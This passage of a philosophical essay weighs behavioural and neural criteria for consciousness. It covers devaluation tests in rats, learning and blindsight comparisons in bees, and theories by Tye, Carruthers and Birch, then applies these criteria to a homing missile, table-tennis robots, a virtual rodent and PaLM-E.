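The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues used devaluation to test rats. As Carruthers describes their experiments, the rats learned two actions, each of which produced a different food. The researchers then made the rats sick after they had eaten one of the foods. Later they let the rats perform both actions, but neither produced food. The rats stopped performing the action that had produced the food associated with sickness.

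The rats couldn't have learned this during the test, because the test brought no food. Sickness or a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference either, because they avoided only one of the two actions. They seem to have combined knowing that the action brings this food with knowing that the food is now bad, so their response wasn't wired.

The rats passed the test only if they had encountered the food again after the sickness and before the test. Dickinson concludes that they had to learn that they no longer liked it. The experiment shows that something about re-encountering the food updates its value. The rat may or may not feel disgust when this happens, since a machine could also store a new value for a food only after sampling it and registering the result.

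A failure is harder to interpret. An animal that keeps pressing the lever may be acting from habit, it may have forgotten which action brings which food, or the researchers may not have made the food unattractive enough. Honey bees illustrate the last problem. *Devaluation of sucrose 1 M* gives results for 319 bees that learned to stick out their tongues at an odour that came with sugar. Some later received the sugar with quinine, lithium chloride or amygdalin, but this made them no less responsive to the sugar than bees that had received it with water. Since the sugar hadn't lost its value, the bees had no reason to respond less to the odour. Even if it had lost its value and the bees had responded less, this would show only that the odour reminds a bee of something it no longer wants. To show that a bee acts for an outcome, an experiment would have to give it a choice between actions, as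 the rats had.

### Tye's line between caterpillars and bees

The philosopher Michael Tye thinks that whether an animal's behaviour is entirely hardwired does matter to whether it has experiences. Allen-Hermanson (2008) explains Tye's theory in *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds*. On his theory, an experience represents the world without concepts, which is why you can see many more shades of red than you have concepts for. Its content must also be "poised", meaning ready to affect beliefs and desires directly if the creature is paying attention and has the appropriate concepts. Like Evans, Tye ties experience to a system that forms beliefs, but he thinks very simple animals have such a system.

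Caterpillars do not have one, in his view. Carruthers describes caterpillars that climb trees by following the light. When one eye receives more light than the other, the legs on that side move more slowly, so the caterpillar turns towards the light. If the light comes from the bottom of the tree, the caterpillars climb down and starve. The robot with crossed wires steers in almost exactly the same way. Tye says that creatures which can't change their behaviour by assessing what they sense "feel and experience nothing".

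Tye thinks bees are different. They learn which colours and shapes come with a reward, find their way by landmarks and search for new nest sites. He thinks a belief can be as simple as an inner map that the animal steers by, as long as the map interacts rationally with the animal's needs. Since a bee's senses directly affect such states, he concludes that there is something it is like to be a bee.

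Tye's theory sets a definite boundary, which excludes the spinal frog unless its spinal cord forms beliefs. But the evidence about caterpillars shows only that they can't correct their course. The light could still look bright to them, and Tye needs his theory to conclude that it doesn't.

In his later book, *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs* (2016), Tye tries to do without it. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, explains that Tye relies on a rule he credits to Newton, that we should assign the same cause to the same effect. If pain causes people to behave in a certain way after an injury, and an animal behaves the same way after a similar injury, we may infer that the animal feels pain too. A "defeater" can block the inference, for example if we know that something else causes the animal's behaviour.

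Birch, a philosopher of science, objects that the rule attributes experience to too many systems unless Tye can say what counts as a defeater. People often learn to avoid things because they hurt. But rats' spinal cords can also learn avoidance after researchers disconnect them from the brain, and so can a nematode worm with 302 neurons. Tye could answer that the missing brain is a defeater for the spinal cord. But bees' brains are built differently from ours, and he denies that this difference is a defeater. He needs some theory of what experience depends on to explain why one difference matters and the other doesn't. The rule also implies that Pflüger's frog felt the acid unless something blocks the inference, which is close to Lewes's conclusion.

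### Are bees natural blindsighters?

Allen-Hermanson accepts much of Tye's earlier theory but, unlike Tye, concludes that bees aren't conscious. He argues that if bees don't have beliefs, Tye's theory implies that they aren't conscious. If their simple learning and steering do count as having beliefs, then people with blindsight probably have beliefs of the same kind about things they say they can't see, so such beliefs wouldn't be enough for experience.

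Allen-Hermanson points out that blindsight patients improve with practice, and that a word in the blind field can affect how a patient understands an ambiguous spoken word. If the unseen word is "river", for example, the patient is more likely to take "bank" to mean the side of a river. Helen, a monkey who had lost her primary visual cortex, moved around freely without being prompted to guess. So even unprompted learning and navigation might occur without visual experience. He thinks bees could live entirely this way.

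His proposed test comes from experiments by Petra Stoerig and Alan Cowey on monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain. In the first task, a light flashed briefly on a screen and the monkey touched the place where it had been. The monkeys did this very well on both sides. In the second task, there was sometimes no light, and the monkey had to touch a white square to indicate this. When a light appeared on the blind side, the monkeys touched the square, so they classified as absent the kind of light they could locate in the first task.

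For bees, artificial flowers would serve as landing pads. A bee would first learn to land on whichever pad had briefly lit up. It would then have to indicate whether there had been a light, by landing on a separate blue pad if there had and on a yellow one if there hadn't. Allen-Hermanson predicts that a natural blindsighter would pass the first test and fail the second.

Bees have no equivalent of the monkeys' good side. A monkey that uses the white square correctly on its good side must understand the task, so its mistakes on the other side are evidence about its vision there. A bee that never learned to use the yellow pad might see the light perfectly well but not have grasped the rule. A better experiment would teach bees to use both pads with bright lights, then check whether they could still find dimmer lights that they classified as absent. Even then, a bee might classify a dim light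 as absent out of caution, as Phillips says of GY.

In *Bees, blindsight, and consciousness* (January 2026), Tamietto, Orsenigo and Chittka argue that bees are much more flexible than blindsight patients. Blindsight tends not to support perceptual constancy, combine information from different senses, or carry over from one situation to another. Bees can recognise by sight a shape they learned by touch. They can also choose between groups of items by number, whatever the items' arrangement, colour or shape.

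This is a good reason to doubt that a bee sees only as well as a blindsight patient. The comparison is still incomplete. Tamietto and colleagues predict that people and monkeys with blindsight would fail the number test, but nobody has given it to them. They also predict that bees could tell apart shapes that differ in the ratio of length to width, which blindsight patients cannot do, but nobody has tried this with bees. Even if bees did better than blindsight patients, that would not guarantee that they have experiences, because blindsight shows that some abilities can occur without reported seeing but does not show that all the others require it.

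### Carruthers on beliefs and consciousness

Carruthers is confident that bees have beliefs, but he doesn't think this settles whether they are conscious. Dickinson held that a creature has real beliefs and desires only if it represents its actions as causing outcomes. Carruthers objects that a bird flying to its store of seeds doesn't have to represent its flight as a cause. It only has to combine its desire for the seeds with information about where they are.

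Bees seem to do the same. Suppose a bee has learned that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive. If it is at the hive and wants nectar, it flies 200 metres north. If it is at the flowers and wants to go home, it uses the same information to fly 200 metres south. Because the bee uses the information differently depending on its goal, the response isn't hardwired. The bee also considers the food's quality and distance when it decides whether to perform the dance that tells other bees where to go.

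The bee might have a separate built-in mechanism for each task. Carruthers thinks this very implausible, because the bee would need at least five such mechanisms, each repeating the same calculation of distance and direction. But the mechanisms could share one calculation, with a switch that reverses the direction once the bee has fed. The bee would then be a more elaborate version of the robot with a battery switch. To rule this out, we would want to see bees put a known location to a new use, or change their route when a familiar food loses its value. Evidence that bees have mental maps would also help, but it is mixed. Other scientists couldn't replicate one well-known experiment. In another, bees released far from home may have relied either on a map or on landmarks they had linked to the direction of the hive.

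Carruthers treats consciousness as "quite another" question. In a 2000 book, he concluded that bees probably have no experience. At the time he held a higher-order theory of consciousness, on which experience depends on a creature's ability to represent its own mental states, and bees are unlikely to have that ability. He could therefore grant bees everything that Tye did, including beliefs, desires and simple practical reasoning, and still deny that they felt anything.

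Birch reports that Carruthers later took a more radical view. He argued that if human consciousness is just broadcast in a global workspace, there is no fact of the matter about which other animals are conscious, because their cognitive systems resemble that workspace to different degrees. This conclusion follows only if the workspace theory is a complete account of human experience. Even then, the argument gives no reason why a rough resemblance couldn't be enough for consciousness.

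### A model of the body in space

The neuroscientist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein (not the Klein who wrote about the frogs) start from the brain rather than from beliefs. They rely on the neuroscientist Björn Merker's theory that human experience depends on the midbrain, an ancient part of the brain beneath the cortex. The midbrain combines information from several senses into a model of the moving body in its surroundings, which it uses to direct movement. Barron and Klein argued in 2016 that the central complex, a region in the middle of an insect's brain, does the same. They infer that if such a model is enough for experience in vertebrates, it is enough in insects.

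This is a phenomenal criterion, and it would separate two of the nineteenth-century frogs. Pflüger's frog had no midbrain, but experimenters also removed only the cerebral hemispheres from some frogs and left the optic lobes, which are part of the midbrain. T. H. Huxley described such a frog as able to see, jump, swim and keep its balance, but it did these things only when prompted and wouldn't even feed itself. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that when he irritated such a frog's hind legs, it hopped towards a window and round a barrier in its way. When he moved the barrier, the frog took a different route. Although this frog no longer seemed to want anything, on Merker's theory it may well have kept its experience.

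As Birch points out, the argument depends on the evidence for Merker's theory. Merker relies heavily on children born with most of their cortex missing, who turn towards things and seem to recognise their families. But these children usually have some cortex left, and they can't report what they experience. People with blindsight say that they see nothing in the blind field, even though their midbrain is intact. Barron and Klein also cite scans that show midbrain activity in people waking from anaesthesia. But the scans show activity in parts of the cortex too, and the researchers judged that people were conscious by whether they opened their eyes when asked, which doesn't prove that they felt anything.

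Bees seem to take account of their own bodies. Bee-ing Human, a project at Newcastle University, describes how bumblebees flying towards a narrow gap pause, tilt their bodies and pass through sideways. A model of the body in space would explain this, but so would a fixed rule relating gap width to flight angle. Even if bees have a detailed model, they might use it only to steer. Barron and Klein would then be attributing experience to an animal whose responses were entirely hardwired.

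### Birch's search for a cluster

Birch proposes starting with people and finding out which abilities conscious perception makes easier. His "facilitation hypothesis" is that perceiving a stimulus consciously, rather than unconsciously, assists a cluster of abilities involving that stimulus. We can accept this without choosing between theories of consciousness, though it excludes the view that experience has no effect on thought. Birch suggests three abilities for the cluster.

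In trace conditioning, a person hears a tone and, after a pause, feels a puff of air on her eye. In experiments by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, people learned to blink at the right moment only if they were aware of how the tone and the puff were related. People without this awareness could still learn when the two overlapped, though a later study failed to confirm that result.

The next ability is quickly learning that a rule has reversed. Travers, Frith and Shea showed people arrows that predicted where a target would appear, then reversed the rule. People who saw the arrows learned the first rule and adjusted to the reversal within 100 trials, but those for whom a second image masked the arrows did not adjust in that time.

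Birch also includes learning across the senses, where the human evidence is less clear. One study found that people could associate sights and sounds without being conscious of either. Birch suspects that some participants heard a sound but didn't recognise it as a name.

Bees can do at least part of what trace conditioning requires, which is for an animal to time its response to a neutral signal such as a tone. Honey bees learned to link an odour with sugar that came about five seconds later, but there is no evidence that they learned the length of the gap, and some of the smell may have lingered. Bumblebees can learn intervals, though. When sugar came 6, 12 or 36 seconds after a first reward, they waited longer to stick out their tongues for the longer intervals. The Debrief's *Bees Can Tell Time* describes an experiment in which bees learned to tell a half-second flash of light from one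 of two and a half seconds. Neither of these timing results is trace conditioning, because the bees did not have to time a response to a neutral signal.

Rapid reversal learning is well established in bees. If researchers swap the colours that mark nectar and no nectar, bees quickly learn the new rule. Bumblebees can also apply what they learn with one sense to another. Those that had found sugar with a cross-shaped pattern of scent later preferred a cross-shaped pattern that they could see. They can also transfer learning between touch and sight, although a critic quoted in Scientific American thinks they may carry over only the difference between rounded surfaces and sharp edges, without recognising the object.

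These abilities alone wouldn't persuade someone who thinks that bees do all of this unconsciously. Birch therefore proposes trying to make the bees' perception unconscious, for example by following the stimulus with a mask. If trace conditioning, reversal learning and learning across the senses all disappeared together under masking, while simpler learning survived, the bees would show the same pattern as people. Birch thinks this would also be evidence that the mask had worked, which is otherwise hard to know in an animal that can't report what it sees.

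No results of this kind existed when Birch made the proposal in 2020. In their 2026 article, Tamietto and colleagues still only propose tests of awareness for bees and report no masking results. They suggest, for example, letting bees decline a difficult choice or stake a larger reward on it, to see whether their confidence can vary independently of their accuracy. They also describe a test in which a cue appears on the opposite side from the target. People and monkeys find the target faster if they consciously see the cue, because they learn to look the other way, but more slowly if they process the cue unconsciously.

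The main difficulty with masking is that it makes a stimulus harder to discriminate as well as less likely to be conscious. The philosopher Matthias Michel calls this difference in discriminability a difference in signal strength, according to a summary of his paper *Consciousness doesn't do that*. Suppose simple learning requires a signal of strength 1 and each of Birch's three abilities requires a strength of 3. A mask that weakens the signal from 4 to 2 will then remove all three abilities and leave simple learning intact. Birch predicts this pattern, but it would occur even in a bee that had never experienced anything.

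The test with the opposite cue is less open to this objection, since a weaker signal should reduce the cue's effect, not reverse it. But looking away is a learned response that might need a strong signal, while a weak one might be enough to attract attention. Researchers can check for this in people by matching signal strength across conditions in which the subjects' reports differ, but they can't do this with bees, which give no reports.

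### Is flexibility evidence of experience?

Nothing about these animals shows that flexibility is necessary for experience. To establish that, we would need inflexible animals that we already knew felt nothing, and we don't have any. We have evidence of what caterpillars and spinal frogs can do, but people who say that neither has experience are relying on a theory or a strong intuition. Flexibility doesn't guarantee experience either, unless something like Tye's theory is true.

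Passing a test like devaluation may be evidence that an animal is conscious, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many unconscious animals would also pass, which nobody knows. Suppose you think a bee is as likely as not to be conscious, and that 90% of conscious animals and 60% of unconscious ones would pass. If the bee passes, the probability that it is conscious rises from 50% to 60%. If nearly all unconscious animals would pass too, passing would barely change that probability. People who point out that a robot could do the same thing are in effect saying that many unconscious animals would pass. They may be right, but a robot that passes shows only that such behaviour is possible without experience (if the robot has none), not how often evolution has produced it that way.

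Passing more tests should strengthen the evidence, but less than we might expect. If three abilities each gave odds of 90:60 independently, together they would raise the probability to about 77%. Birch expects them to be far from independent, because he thinks they all depend on conscious perception and so appear and disappear together. Once a bee had shown two of them, the third would add little. If the abilities did appear and disappear together, that would be strong evidence that they share a mechanism. But that mechanism might just make information widely available, which would be evidence of access. It would also be evidence of experience only if access and experience occur together in bees, as they usually do in people.

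Different kinds of flexibility also deserve different weight. The frog's varied wiping deserves little, because a fixed rule could produce it and the frog never changes its goal. A rat that avoids an action because its outcome has lost its value comes much closer to how people use what they consciously perceive. Bees fall somewhere between the two on present evidence, nearer to the rat if Carruthers is right about how bees navigate. Birch takes no side on whether bees are conscious, which still seems reasonable without results from masking experiments.

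## Applying the criteria to artificial systems

Access is easier to judge in machines than in animals. Engineers usually know where each signal in a robot goes because they made the connections, whereas researchers have to infer from a bee's behaviour what it can do with the things it senses. This advantage may not hold when the connections run through a large trained network. Experience is harder to judge in machines, because they lack the human brain that gives us reason to trust another person's reports.

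### What four machines do with what they sense

Many homing missiles steer by a rule called proportional navigation. If another ship keeps getting closer to yours and its direction from you never changes, the two ships will collide. A missile uses the same principle to hit its target, so its guidance system turns it whenever the direction to the target starts to shift. The rule is *a* = *NVω*, where *a* is the missile's sideways acceleration, *N* is a constant of about 3 to 5, *V* is the speed at which the gap is closing, and *ω* is how fast the direction to the target is rotating. A gyroscope measures the missile's own turning so that the guidance system can subtract it. In a simple missile, *ω* has no other use, and no part of the missile can combine it with other information to work out that the target is an airliner and that the missile should turn away.

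In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) sort systems by how they transform information. Class I systems pass on their input unchanged or rescaled, Class II systems transform it by a fixed rule, and Class III systems change the rule itself through their own activity. The missile seems to belong in Class II, along with feedback controllers and, they suggest, blindsight. They consider Class III necessary for agency but not sufficient. These classes don't match the distinction between wired and flexible responses, though. The light-following robot that turns its wheels harder on a slippery floor changes its own rule, which seems to put it in Class III, but it still uses the light only to steer.

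Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that the company's table-tennis robot, Ace, won matches against seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, under official rules. According to AIhub, nine cameras locate the ball and three more systems measure its spin. Ace learned to play by model-free reinforcement learning, finding out by trial and error which movements work, without a separate model to predict their results. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026) explains that Ace's controllers went straight from training in simulation to playing matches. Winning doesn't show how many uses a robot has for what it senses, because a controller could beat a professional even if it used the ball's spin only to adjust the stroke.

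*From Hitter to Player* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that has only played a recreational opponent but is a better test case because its builders separated strategy from movement. Once per stroke, a strategy network receives 21 numbers, which give five recent positions of the ball, the positions of the robot and its opponent, and the spot the robot last aimed at. The network then picks one of nine regions of the table. A separate calculation works out how the racket must meet the ball to send it there, and another network controls the robot's 29 joints, updating its commands 50 times a second. Only the strategy network receives the opponent's position, so that position can change where the robot aims but not how it carries out the shot.

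With the movement system frozen, the strategy won 89% of simulated points against aiming at the centre, 82% against random aiming, and 73% against aiming away from the opponent. But the 21 numbers don't include the score, so the robot uses the same strategy at 10–3 and at 9–9. Clark and Toribio's imaginary robot, which tried not to win by too much, was more sensitive to its goals. To make the real robot let a child win, the researchers would have to retrain or replace its strategy network.

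The movement system looks more flexible if we consider it alone. With a different target, it will hit the same incoming ball differently, without retraining. But in the complete robot, the target is just one step in turning the positions of the ball and players into a stroke. The target would be more like a goal if another part of the robot could revise it.

The third machine is a simulated animal, the "virtual rodent" that Josh Merel and colleagues built in 2019. Its body is modelled on a laboratory rat's and has 38 degrees of freedom. A single network with memory controls the body using simulated vision and signals about posture, and it learned four tasks by reinforcement learning. Vision, memory and posture can all influence the same decision, so free use of the information is possible. However, nothing in the rodent's world moves by itself, and the rodent seems to rely on stock movements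 such as running, jumping and rearing. Its vision may do little more than select the next movement.

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, compare reinforcement learning with theories like O'Regan and Noë's. They see a resemblance, because a learning agent gathers its own data by acting, but they warn against treating the two as equivalent. They also ask whether an agent's standards of success come from the agent itself or from outside. The virtual rat's standards came from outside, since its programmers set them.

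The last machine, PaLM-E, which Danny Driess and colleagues described in 2023, joins a language model to a fast controller. The language model receives camera images and a written request, and produces a plan in words. A separately trained controller then carries out each step, using the camera as it goes. As new images arrive, the language model can use each one to choose the next step, revise the plan or answer a question about the scene. Most people would count this as strict access. The controller's own processing may not meet that standard. If a block slides north while the robot's arm is pushing it east, the controller may correct the push without passing on any information about how it did so.

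If PaLM-E's plans change appropriately when the request or the scene changes, it is relating information to goals. One objection is that it only imitates planning, because it learned to predict human text and its controller learned to copy human movements. But this objection is about how the system learned, and people also learn to plan partly by imitation. The objection has more force against calling PaLM-E an agent, since it never learned from the success or failure of its own actions.

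A robot that describes its actions doesn't necessarily plan them. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026), a review of robots that use language, excludes systems in which language only labels or describes behaviour afterwards. It examines which changes in a robot's behaviour can be attributed to language. We should apply the same test to access, because a plan that doesn't affect the robot's movements isn't controlling them. Some newer designs also don't separate the planner from the controller. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) describes EmbodiedGPT, which learns to map sensory input directly to actions. A diagram of such a robot won't show what each signal can be used for, so researchers would have to test the robot or study the network's internal workings.

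### Five criteria compared

The table applies five criteria to the four machines. The two access columns show whether sensory information is available in each sense of access, and the other three show whether each theory implies that the machine has experience.

| Machine | Strict access | Loose access | Sensorimotor theory | Recurrent processing | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
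| Homing missile | No | Yes | No: it has mastery but doesn't plan | No, unless its image processing has suitable loops | Little or none on an ordinary chip |
| Dong and colleagues' table-tennis robot | No, or very little: it only chooses where to aim | Yes | Probably not, or very slight | No: its networks are feedforward | Little or none on an ordinary chip |
| Virtual rat | Unclear: it may only select routines | Yes | Probably not, unless it plans | Yes if any feedback loop is enough; otherwise unclear | Little or none on an ordinary chip |
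| PaLM-E with its robot | Yes for what the language model can use | Yes | Unclear: it plans, but may lack mastery | Probably not: its loop runs through its own output | Little or none on an ordinary chip |

The loose access criterion gives the same result for all these machines. So does integrated information theory, because its measure, φ, depends on the physical circuit and not on the program. A program may contain a loop between A and B, but on an ordinary processor A and B are numbers that the same hardware fetches and updates in turn. Supporters of the theory conclude that digital computers are unlikely to be conscious whatever they run. Building the loop into the physical connections of a special chip could change the result, even if the robot behaved as before.

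The table-tennis robot estimates the ball's speed from nine stored positions, which cover about 80 milliseconds. This gives it a short memory of the ball, but the memory doesn't send later results back to earlier stages. The virtual rat's network does have internal feedback, so the rat would be conscious under the simplest form of Lamme's theory. A stricter version would also require the feedback to organise what the rat sees into a scene.

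Unlike the missile, the table-tennis robot has almost no bodiliness with respect to the ball or the opponent. An external system tracks both, so turning the robot's head doesn't change the positions it receives. On O'Regan and Noë's view, this makes the robot's state less like seeing, though it doesn't affect whether the robot can plan. Similarly, a human player who received only lists of coordinates might know where the ball was without seeing it.

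### The indicator method

In a 2023 report that they revised in 2025, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed a way to assess machines for consciousness without choosing a single theory. They assume computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for experience, whatever performs them. They then look in the machine for features drawn from several theories compatible with this view. The 2023 report lists fourteen of these indicators, taken from recurrent processing, global workspace and higher-order theories, among others. It leaves out integrated information theory, which conflicts with computational functionalism. A system with more of the indicators is a better candidate for consciousness. The researchers don't turn the list into a score, because some indicators may be necessary for consciousness while hardly raising its probability on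 their own.

Two of the indicators concern agency and embodiment, and they matter most for sensorimotor systems. A system meets the agency indicator if it learns from feedback and selects its outputs to pursue goals. Reinforcement learning is arguably enough for this. The case for consciousness is stronger if the system also responds flexibly to competing goals, as an animal does when it is both hungry and thirsty. Such an animal has to compare different kinds of needs, which may require bringing information together in one place. Some researchers think that pleasure and displeasure provide a common scale for these comparisons.

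A system has the embodiment indicator if it models how its outputs change its inputs and uses this model in perception or control. Suppose a robot's arm moves at two metres per second and the camera image arrives 50 milliseconds late, so the arm is ten centimetres from where the image shows it. The robot can predict the arm's current position from the commands it has sent, then correct the prediction as new images arrive. A similar model can help a robot tell whether a shift in the image came from its own movement or from something outside. A system can meet this condition with a simulated body. It isn't enough to plan with a model of how the world responds, as a program that plays Go can do.

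The missile lacks the agency indicator because it doesn't learn. It may also lack the embodiment indicator, because its gyroscope measures how the missile has turned but doesn't predict the effects of its commands. The virtual rat has the agency indicator because it learned from rewards. Whether it has the embodiment indicator depends on whether its network learned to distinguish its own effects from other changes, which its static world may never have required. PaLM-E has the best case for strict access, but the ability to plan doesn't guarantee either indicator, and its case for both is weak because its parts learned separately by imitation.

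The agency indicator raises a problem for the method. If an engineer copies the virtual rat's finished network into a second computer, the copy will perform the same computations from then on, though it has never learned anything itself. If computational functionalism is true, the copy should be as conscious as the original. So either the indicator has to depend on what a system can do now, such as continue to learn, or we should treat past learning only as a clue to how the system works.

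### How many indicators a wired controller can have

A wired controller can satisfy eight of the fourteen indicators. It can have feedback loops in its vision, organise what it detects into a scene, and use predictive coding, in which one part of a network predicts the input to another. It can have noisy perception and a smooth, sparse code, in which similar things produce similar activity and only a few units respond to each. It can also contain specialised modules that work in parallel, learn from feedback to pursue one goal, and model how its movements affect its senses. None of these eight indicators requires the system to use what it senses for more than one purpose.

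Four more indicators are arguable. A controller could estimate how reliable each sensor reading is, or model its own attention. Andrew Wilterson and Michael Graziano trained a small network to catch a falling ball by moving a "spotlight" that removed noise from part of its view. The network did much better when it also received a signal showing where the spotlight was. This satisfies only part of the attention indicator, because the signal didn't predict anything. A controller could also have a limited workspace and broadcast its contents to every module, if we allow a workspace without a planner.

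The remaining two indicators are harder for a wired system to satisfy. One requires using a workspace to call on different modules in turn for complex tasks, and the other requires a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions. A wired controller would also fail to respond flexibly to competing goals, which is the most important part of the agency indicator.

Having eight of fourteen indicators does not mean that a controller is more than halfway to consciousness. Butlin and colleagues suggest that three of the eight (feedback loops, parallel modules and noisy perception) may do little by themselves to make consciousness more likely. But the count does show that a wired controller can have many of the features that phenomenal theories associate with consciousness, and the indicators it lacks mostly concern access.

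### Choosing a level of description

The indicator method can't help someone who rejects computational functionalism. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) try to include such people by describing a system at five levels: its behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, its organisation as an organism, and its interaction with its environment. They assign each major theory to the level that is critical according to that theory, and look for indicators there. For example, they assign global workspace theory to the level of computations and integrated information theory to the level of causal structure.

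They then combine the evidence at each level with how likely a person thinks it is that the level is critical. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose only the computational and organismic levels are in question, and a planning robot has a 60% chance of being conscious if the computational level is critical and a 1% chance if the organismic level is. Someone who is 80% confident that the computational level is critical gets an overall probability of about 48% (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.01). Someone who is only 10% confident gets about 7%, even though the two people agree about everything the robot does.

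Chandaria and colleagues found a similar spread when they applied their full model to current language models. The probability of consciousness ranged from below 1% to roughly 80%, depending on the assumptions. They say this spread shows how sensitive the answer is and isn't an estimate of the real range. Their method makes it easier to see why two people disagree, but it gives little help in choosing the weights. They checked that the model gives sensible results for a human and a thermostat. Those are easy cases, because a human has nearly everything that any theory requires and a thermostat has almost none of it. A robot with rich perception and no planner would test the weights much better, but nobody knows what result the model should give for it.

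### Awareness without experience

In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) propose assessing machines without considering experience. They use "awareness" for a system's abilities to process, store and use information in pursuit of goals, and they recommend profiling these abilities for each machine. A profile has several dimensions, so a machine can do well on one and badly on another. It should also take account of the machine's purpose, apply to swarms as well as single robots, and help predict performance. The missile might have very fast awareness of one target's direction and almost none of anything else, while PaLM-E's awareness would be slower and much broader.

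Having an awareness profile resembles access consciousness, but Meertens and colleagues point out that access-conscious information is available to a subject, whereas a swarm of drones can have an awareness profile even if no single subject has access to the information. Engineers can measure these profiles now, and knowing what a robot will notice is often more important to them than knowing whether it feels anything.

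The main weakness is the word "awareness". Meertens and colleagues chose it partly to avoid the debate about consciousness, but many people use the two words interchangeably, and O'Regan and Noë called machines "aware" when they meant something close to conscious. A company that advertised a robot's high awareness score could mislead people into thinking the robot was conscious. The profiles also can't be used to determine whether a wired system has experience, because they were designed to exclude that question.

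### The capacity to halt

In *The Sensation Modulating Network*, Nagarjuna and Karnam (2026) are more willing to discuss experience. They argue that experience directed at an object requires the capacity to halt, which they call "haltability", though they don't say that halting produces experience. For example, you can hold your arm still by tensing the muscles that bend it and the muscles that straighten it at the same time. You are actively keeping the arm in place and can quickly let it go. They think halting makes attention possible because it creates a gap in which a creature can keep something available, turn away from it and come back to it. Without such gaps, in their view, nothing could be an object for the creature.

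The proposal fits the missile well, since the missile reacts continuously until it hits or misses. The gap also resembles what an access criterion requires, because a creature that can delay its response may use the information for something else. But engineers can easily make a machine stop. Nagarjuna and Karnam reply that a motor holding a position set by someone else doesn't count, because the opposing process must be part of how the body maintains itself. That makes the condition more demanding, but it then seems to depend heavily on self-maintenance.

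Nagarjuna and Karnam have built simulations to test parts of the design. In one, a unit resumed its movement after a halt in 121 to 172 milliseconds, compared with 311 for a contrasting design. Such results can show that a body built this way behaves as predicted, but not that experience requires such a body. Paralysed people are a difficulty for the theory, because someone who can't tense her muscles can still see a cup and attend to it. Nagarjuna and Karnam also describe holding attention still, so they could reply that this kind of halting is enough. But if attention can halt without muscles, opposing muscles may be less important than they suppose.

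### An agent designed to feel

In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) think that the most basic kind of consciousness is feeling, such as hunger or the alarm of suffocation, and that vision and thought become conscious only with its help. They are developing a simple agent that has to meet three competing needs to stay "alive" in a virtual world. It can't speak, so they propose to use its structure and how it works to infer whether it feels anything.

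Solms and colleagues base their argument on three features of needs. First, a lack of oxygen is bad for a suffocating animal even if it isn't bad for anything else, so its value depends on the animal's point of view. Second, needs differ in kind. If an animal's overheating and suffocation both rate 8 out of 10, it can't just cool down until the total is acceptable, because it would still suffocate. Third, an animal can't attend to every need at once, so it has to give one priority. Solms and colleagues conclude that a state that is good or bad for the system, distinct in quality and selected over others simply is a feeling.

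The agent works on whichever need it infers is most pressing, given its other needs and the opportunities around it. It keeps adjusting its plan according to how confident it is that the plan will work, and handles its other needs with fixed routines. Solms and colleagues think that only the prioritised need is felt, much as you notice your breathing when it becomes difficult. They therefore consider wired responses unfelt, so their phenomenal criterion excludes these responses, as strict access does.

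The weak point is the inference that a state that is bad for a system also feels bad to it. Drought is bad for a plant, whether or not the plant feels anything. A greenhouse controller could also track temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide separately, work on the most urgent problem and leave the others to fixed routines, but few people would think it felt anything. Solms and colleagues could reply that the controller isn't trying to survive and doesn't adjust its confidence in its own plans. But their agent's survival consists of numbers in a program. They also note that the agent doesn't currently observe its own uncertainty, which is a property of the probabilities it uses. That makes it harder to see why the uncertainty should be felt.

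They also report that such an agent can show a behaviour that many scientists take as a sign of feeling in animals. Rats return to places where they have received drugs such as morphine, which have no nutritional value. If a simple program does something similar, that might be evidence that it feels pleasure, or it might show that the test is weaker than scientists thought. We could choose the first explanation only if we had some other reason to believe that the program feels anything.

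### The view that only living things are conscious

Some philosophers and neuroscientists would answer "no" for every machine in the table because none is alive. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on life. Meertens and colleagues report that Block suggested in 2025 that consciousness may need a biological basis below the level of computation, which he called the "meat condition". The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that computers resemble living things closely enough to be conscious, citing the constant activity of molecules in water that lets cells run their metabolism.

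One argument for this view is that living things have something at stake. A cell has to keep taking in energy and repairing itself or it will fall apart. If a robot's battery runs out, the robot stops, and someone can recharge it a year later. The low battery is a problem for whoever wants the robot to work, but perhaps not for the robot. On this view, a heat-detecting missile and a heat-detecting snake differ in more than what they can do with the information, because only the snake's life depends on using it well.

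Unlike artificial systems, living things have their survival at stake, but it is unclear why that should produce experience. Bacteria and plants have their survival at stake too, and most people don't conclude that they feel anything. Defenders of the biological view can say that life is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Their evidence is that every creature we know to be conscious is alive. But these creatures also all evolved on Earth and are made largely of carbon compounds, so the pattern doesn't show which shared feature matters.

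Two systems could regulate their energy by the same computations, even though one would die if it stopped regulating and the other secretly gets all the energy it needs from an operator. Only the first keeps itself alive, so if that difference affects whether they are conscious, computational functionalism is false. Cases like this show what functionalists and their critics disagree about, but we can't use them as evidence unless we already know which systems feel something.

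The biological view may also allow for consciousness in some machines. Solms and colleagues quote Seth as accepting that robots with physical bodies could have real, though non-biological, ways of keeping themselves within safe limits, and that such robots might be "artificially alive". They take this as support for their project. But Seth is describing physical robots that need energy and have to keep their structure intact, whereas the agent in their project exists in a virtual world. A robot that had to find its own power and repair its own joints would be closer to what Seth describes.

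### Adding or removing a planner

Suppose an engineer gives Dong and colleagues' table-tennis robot a language model that tracks the score, chooses where to aim and can explain its tactics. The robot's movement system stays the same. If that system processed the ball without any experience before, adding a planner doesn't obviously give it an experience of the ball. The language model might have experiences of its own, but an access criterion would cover only the information that reaches it. If the language model received the score and the opponent's position but not the ball's speed, the robot still wouldn't be conscious of the speed, even by that criterion.

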